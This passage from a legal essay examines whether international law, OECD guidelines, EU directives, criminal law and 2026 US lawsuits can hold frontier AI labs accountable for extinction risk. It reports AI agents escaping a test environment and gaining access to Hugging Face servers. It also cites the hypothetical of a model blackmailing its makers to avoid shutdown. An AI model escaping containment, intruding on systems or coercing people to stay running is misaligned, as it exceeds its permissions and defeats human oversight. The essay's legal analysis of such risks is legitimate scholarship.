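Consultation is a bigger problem. Ruggie had in mind people such as villagers beside a mine or workers in a garment factory, whom a company can find and who share interests. The risk of extinction affects everyone on Earth, including the lab's own staff, patients who hope for a cure and children too young to have a view. The lab could choose whom to listen to, and would probably find support for whatever it already planned.

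No UN body can punish a company that ignores the principles. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of five experts, can write to a company about alleged abuses and publish the letter, but it can't order the company to do anything. It has said little so far about frontier labs. Its 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment*, covers states and businesses that use AI but do not develop it, and concentrates on systems built for specific tasks. The group does note that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. A separate 2025 report by the UN human-rights office covered companies that design and develop AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*.

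### Türk's speech and open letter

Türk had long held that the Guiding Principles applied to the technology industry. According to the Benton Institute's *"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers*, he told companies their products should already comply with the principles, regardless of any new regulation.

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, the UN rights chief applied human rights to the danger of extinction, or something close to it. He said he shared the fear of people inside the industry that advanced AI might be "an existential risk to humanity" (*HRC 63*, 2026, the UN's recording and transcript). In his view, a system is "too powerful" if it breaks out of its test environment or blackmails its makers to stay switched on. Katanich writes in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* that this appeared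 to refer partly to an incident that came to light in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled environment, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and gained full access to one.

Volker Turk called for countries that host AI companies to agree on red lines, for independent verification, and for the industry to cooperate more closely on security. It is unclear whether he meant extinction by "existential risk". The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reported that he did not elaborate, and that his spokeswoman spoke of damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.

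The open letter followed on 14 September. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), a reprint of a report by the UN's news service, quotes him as calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He welcomed Amodei's proposal to pace development, but said no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". РАПСИ's *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), in Russian, gives a fuller account of his requests to companies. He wanted them to build a sector-wide system of human rights due diligence, with agreed safety standards and independent monitoring of how companies apply them.

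He asked more of the states that host the labs, saying they should make human rights due diligence mandatory, require companies to report serious incidents, and hold those companies to account. According to RAPSI, he also wanted technically competent, independent inspectors to have access to models, documentation and test environments. He named China and the United States as the leading hosts and urged them to align their rules so that neither gained an advantage from laxer ones.

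Türk wrote of an "obligation" when he addressed host states and of responsibility when he addressed companies. This is Ruggie's distinction, and he did not accuse any lab of breaking international law. He asked for less than the global moratorium on frontier AI that more than 60 organisations and experts have demanded (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). His letter is not legally binding, but it makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Guiding Principles cover sweatshops and not extinction. *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he was still criticising how AI was run in November.

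### Complaints under the OECD Guidelines

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has its own Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. More than 50 governments support them, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The chapter on human rights follows the UN Guiding Principles, and a 2023 update added more on due diligence for technology. The Guidelines do not bind companies either, but each government must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end.

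In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, which they accused of supplying spyware to Bahrain. The office could not confirm the sale, but it found that Gamma's approach to human rights and due diligence had fallen short of the Guidelines. That is encouraging for a complaint about extinction risk, because the complainants won a finding about the company's process without having to prove the harm.

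This complaint process is available now and could be used against all three labs. A complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic would normally go to the American contact point, in the State Department, and a complaint about Google DeepMind's work in London would go to the British contact point. But a company can refuse mediation, and no contact point can fine it or stop a training run. The American contact point has traditionally declined to say whether a company has breached the Guidelines.

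### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU has gone furthest in turning the Guiding Principles into law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to identify, prevent and reduce harm to human rights, including potential harm. Its annex lists the right to life under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights among those rights. The national laws that carry out the directive therefore give companies part of a duty that the Covenant places only on states.

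After complaints about red tape, the EU weakened the directive in early 2026. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The amendments removed a common EU rule on civil liability and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

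Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is far above the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered if their European sales are large enough by then, which seems likely at their current growth rate. The duty would cover a lab's own training runs, even in California, but would barely extend to what customers do with a finished model. Nobody has tested whether a regulator would treat extinction risk as a potential harm to the right to life, though based on the wording, it should. A lab that failed in this duty would break the law of an EU country, not international law.

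### The unfinished treaty

In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights. The United States and the United Kingdom voted against. After eleven rounds of talks, the last in October 2025, governments had not agreed on a text. In November 2025 Türk reaffirmed his support for the negotiations, according to the United Nations.

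Even a finished treaty might not hold an AI lab directly to international law. The 2023 draft would require states to regulate companies and make them liable under national law, but it places no direct obligations on companies. Negotiators have largely avoided such obligations, which caused the Norms to fail in 2004. If the United States did not join, the treaty would affect OpenAI mainly through the laws and courts of other countries where it does business.

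## Arguments that companies or their executives are liable directly

Some lawyers argue that international law already binds companies, even without a treaty on business and human rights. They cite treaties on mining and pollution, a few court cases against companies, and criminal trials of individuals. These are good evidence that international law can apply to a private company, but it is much harder to show that it applies to a lab that has endangered everyone without causing any deaths.

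### The theory of corporate human-rights duties

In *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors* (2006), Andrew Clapham, a professor of international law in Geneva, argues that companies have human-rights duties under international law, to the extent that they can carry them out. He asks whether a company has the capacity to bear a particular right or duty, because he thinks it unhelpful to ask whether it is a "subject" of international law. Companies have some capacity, since they already sue governments under investment treaties.

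In *Fundamental Rights and the Legal Obligations of Business* (2021), the South African law professor David Bilchitz argues that rights protect people's basic interests, which a company can damage as badly as a government can. Treaties require states to protect people from companies, and in his view this makes sense only if companies already have a duty not to do the harm. On his account, a company's obligations depend on the interest at stake, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the company's own capacity, function and autonomy. These factors would weigh against a frontier lab, because life itself is at stake, the people at risk cannot protect themselves, and nobody has more control over the danger than the lab.

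Supporters also rely on the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which calls on "every individual and every organ of society" to promote respect for human rights. A company is arguably an organ of society. But the Declaration is a General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, and it calls for promoting respect "by teaching and education", which a lab could do without changing how it develops AI.

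The usual reply to Clapham is that an entity can be capable of bearing a duty without having one. A Canadian, for example, is capable of paying French income tax but owes none unless French law imposes it. In *Reparation for Injuries*, the International Court of Justice inferred the UN's rights and duties from the functions that states had given it, but states have given OpenAI no functions.

Bilchitz's argument from the duty to protect is also incomplete, because a state's duty to protect people from a danger doesn't prove that whatever causes the danger has a legal duty as well. States must protect people even from dangers that are nobody's fault. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), for example, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after the authorities failed to protect a town from mudslides. This objection doesn't affect Bilchitz's moral argument, but a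 court would need a rule that states had accepted. Even if a court accepted a general corporate duty not to take life, it would still have to decide whether creating a risk breached that duty.

### Treaties that reach private operators

States can impose duties on private companies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) forbids any state "or natural or juridical person" to appropriate the deep seabed or its minerals, and companies are juridical persons. To explore there, a company needs a state sponsor and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and it is liable for damage its wrongful acts cause.

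This arrangement passes all three tests for a claim. The rules bind the company through its contract and require it to take a precautionary approach. The Authority can order the company to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can hear disputes between the two. A treaty on frontier AI could copy most of this, regulating large training runs instead of mining. But companies might also try to avoid it by seeking permission from a country that hasn't joined. The United States never joined the Convention, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed without the Authority's approval.

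The conventions on nuclear accidents and oil spills work through national law, and victims sue in national courts. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963) makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, and the 1992 convention on oil pollution does the same for the owner of a tanker. Even if no oil leaks, the owner must pay the reasonable costs of preventing pollution when an incident creates a "grave and imminent threat" of it. An ordinary voyage with a full cargo is not an incident, so it does not make the owner liable. By analogy, an ordinary training run would not create liability, though a model's escape might.

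No treaty in force binds AI companies in this way. The Council of Europe's AI convention places its duties on governments, and its principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality", according to the official explanatory report, quoted by Druzin and colleagues. The mining and pollution treaties therefore only partly support Clapham's side. They show that states can bind private operators, but also that states spell out the obligations in detail when they do.

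### Urbaser and Nevsun

In *Urbaser v Argentina* (2016), an investment tribunal came closer than any other to accepting that companies have human-rights duties. Urbaser, a Spanish shareholder in the company that held a water concession in Greater Buenos Aires, had sued Argentina under an investment treaty. Argentina counterclaimed that the company's failure to invest had violated the human right to water. The arbitrators agreed to hear the counterclaim but rejected it, because international law placed the duty to supply water on the state. They added that a duty not to violate human rights could apply directly to private parties.

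That distinction would help a claim against a lab, because the duty not to kill is a duty to abstain. But the remark does not bind other tribunals, and a government can bring a counterclaim only if the company sues first. Suppose Argentina banned an American lab's model and the lab sued under the US-Argentina investment treaty. If the tribunal read the treaty as allowing counterclaims, Argentina might then counterclaim that the model endangered its people.

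*Nevsun v Araya* (2020) went further in one respect, because the victims brought the claim. Eritrean refugees said they had been forced to work at a mine in which Nevsun, a Canadian company, owned a majority stake. Customary international law is part of Canadian common law, so they claimed damages for breaches of the customary rules against slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity. By five votes to four, Canada's Supreme Court refused to dismiss those claims, because it was not "plain and obvious" that customary law did not bind companies. The case shows only that the argument might succeed, because the parties settled later that year, on confidential terms, before any court decided whether Nevsun had broken international law.

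### The Alien Tort Statute after Cisco

From 1980 until 2026, the United States was the main place to bring such claims. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over civil claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Victims of human-rights abuses used it first against foreign officials and then against companies.

The Supreme Court gradually narrowed the Alien Tort Statute. In *Jesner v Arab Bank* (2018), it barred claims against foreign companies. In *Nestlé v Doe* (2021), a case about child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, it held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to support a claim about abuses abroad. But five of the nine justices in *Nestlé* wrote or joined opinions rejecting a blanket immunity for American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been suitable defendants, since they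 are American companies that do much of their work in California.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. On 23 June, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases risk damaging foreign relations. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) concludes that plaintiffs can now sue under the statute for only three wrongs familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct, a promise of safe passage. The ruling may also affect older cases. The military contractor CACI (2026) has asked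 an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the torture of detainees in Iraq.

*Cisco* removed the best-known court for enforcing any duties companies have under international law, but it did not decide that they have none. Claimants can still try suing under other federal statutes, state tort law or foreign law, as Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*.

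### From past abuse to future risk

Even the cases that went well for claimants would be hard to extend to extinction risk. The claimants in *Nevsun* relied on some of the clearest prohibitions in international law. Slavery, for example, has a settled definition, nearly every state accepts the ban, and individuals have faced criminal trials for it since Nuremberg. No rule of that kind sets the probability of extinction at which training a model becomes unlawful. A court would have to choose a threshold, say 1% or 0.01%, without any state practice to guide it.

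The claimants were also identifiable people with injuries that a court could investigate and value in money. Someone who fears extinction has the same complaint as everyone else, and a judge would have to predict what a model might do instead of hearing witnesses describe what happened at a mine. These difficulties would shrink if a lab's model had already killed people, perhaps by helping terrorists make a virus. But claimants would still have to show that the lab had broken a rule of international law, not just that it had been careless.

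### Prosecuting an executive

International criminal law binds individuals directly, including businesspeople. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death because their firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and they knew it was being used to kill people. Under Article 25 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute (1998), the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it could try the head of an AI lab but not the lab itself.

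The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over four crimes: genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression (Promise Institute, *The Crime of Ecocide*). War crimes require an armed conflict and aggression requires a state's use of force, so the crimes left to consider are genocide and crimes against humanity.

Suppose an executive sincerely believes that her company's next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but has it trained anyway, hoping that nobody dies. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". If the model killed everyone, it would kill all the members of every such group, but the executive does not want to destroy any of them. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, under the policy of a state or organisation. A company might count as an organisation,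 although lawyers disagree about how state-like one must be. But the company does not have a policy of attacking civilians if it trains the model hoping that nobody dies.

The general rule on intent in Article 30 is another obstacle. The accused must mean to cause the deaths or be aware that they "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Lubanga* case (2014), the Court's appeals judges took this to mean virtual certainty. A 10% or even 50% chance falls far short of that. Article 30 also excludes negligence unless the Statute expressly provides otherwise, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes. Article 28 makes civilian bosses liable if they consciously disregard clear information about their subordinates' crimes, but engineers who train a dangerous model commit none of the four crimes, and the model is not a person who could commit one.

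The Statute punishes attempts, so a prosecutor does not always have to wait for a death. But attempted murder as a crime against humanity still requires the intent that this executive lacks.

Jurisdiction would be a further problem. The Court can try nationals of member states and anyone accused of crimes committed on their territory. Neither the United States nor China is a member, and either could veto a Security Council referral. The United Kingdom is a member, so the Court would have jurisdiction over a British executive at Google DeepMind. It might also have jurisdiction over an American if people died in member states, but only after the deaths had begun. The United States would be unlikely to hand anyone over, given that it imposed sanctions on several of the Court's judges in 2025.

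Other courts show that international criminal law could cover companies. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. The African Union's Malabo Protocol (2014) would let an African court try companies for 14 crimes, and a prosecutor could prove a company's intention from its policy. But the protocol needs 15 ratifications and had far fewer at the end of 2025. None of the 14 crimes is defined as creating a risk of extinction.

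### A new crime of endangering humanity

The executive in the example is reckless: she knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. National criminal law already punishes some recklessness that hurts nobody. The US Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes that international law add a similar crime, "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity.

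McKinnon, a political theorist, defines near extinction by whether an "extinction mechanism" is at work, not by the number of survivors. Billions of people could be close to extinction if something were about to kill them all, while a few thousand could be safe if they lived in conditions that let them reproduce reliably. She considers conduct dangerous if it creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, so a prosecutor could act before anyone died. In one of her examples, a multinational cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but temperatures soar when it collapses in a financial crash and the spraying stops.

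An AI lab might not be guilty of the crime McKinnon proposes, even though she lists AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. She adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's view that people can disregard exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the danger passes a minimum threshold of likelihood. To pass that threshold, a danger must have a well-understood mechanism, and the conditions for that mechanism must be building up. But she places AI among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence and theory than for climate change, so a defence lawyer would start by arguing that AI does not pass the threshold. The prosecution could answer that AI agents have already escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. That is evidence of how humans might lose control of AI, but not of how everyone would die.

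*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. This would cover a doomsday cult that set out to kill everyone, but not an AI lab that caused extinction unintentionally. Even postericide would apply only to individuals, not companies, if states simply added it to the Rome Statute. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* argues that ecocide, a proposed crime of severe environmental destruction, likewise would not apply to companies without broader changes to the Statute.

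### Lawsuits under national law

Claimants who want to stop the labs now use national law. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026).

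The claim rests on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
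- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The complaint cites the executives' own warnings as evidence. It quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community, through past incidents and possible future harm, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026).

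California law binds these companies, and the court can hear claims under it, but suing over a risk is difficult. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and an extinction that has not happened has caused no such loss. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023. Courts sometimes act against a nuisance before any harm occurs, but usually only if the harm is imminent or nearly certain. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also found lawyers cautious about suing before disaster strikes. The past hacking incidents may therefore be more useful to the plaintiffs than the danger of extinction, although an order to stop the hacking would be much narrower than a halt to development. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no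 judge had ruled.

State governments are suing too. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Tuoi Tre News reported that eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users and want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that these are aligned with human values. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that instead accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development.

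A Dutch climate case is a better precedent for ordering a company to reduce a future danger. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The court relied on the duty of care in Dutch tort law, which it interpreted using human rights and the UN Guiding Principles. An appeal court removed the target in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A court could use similar reasoning to apply human-rights standards against an AI lab without finding that the lab had broken international law. But the judges in the Shell case could draw on decades of agreed climate science.

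New legislation could avoid some of these difficulties. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would impose strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that a lab was careless or its product defective. It would apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A lab could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the liability to its customers.

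The bill applies only after a catastrophe, so it would influence a lab through the fear of paying damages. A lab cannot lose more than it is worth. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, a lab worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after 100,000 deaths, and further deaths, up to human extinction, would cost it nothing more. The bill would give labs a strong reason to prevent accidents they could survive financially, and many of the same precautions might also reduce the risk of extinction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict-liability criminal offences for developers over systemic risks. A legislature could write such an offence to punish developers for creating the risk, before anyone was hurt.
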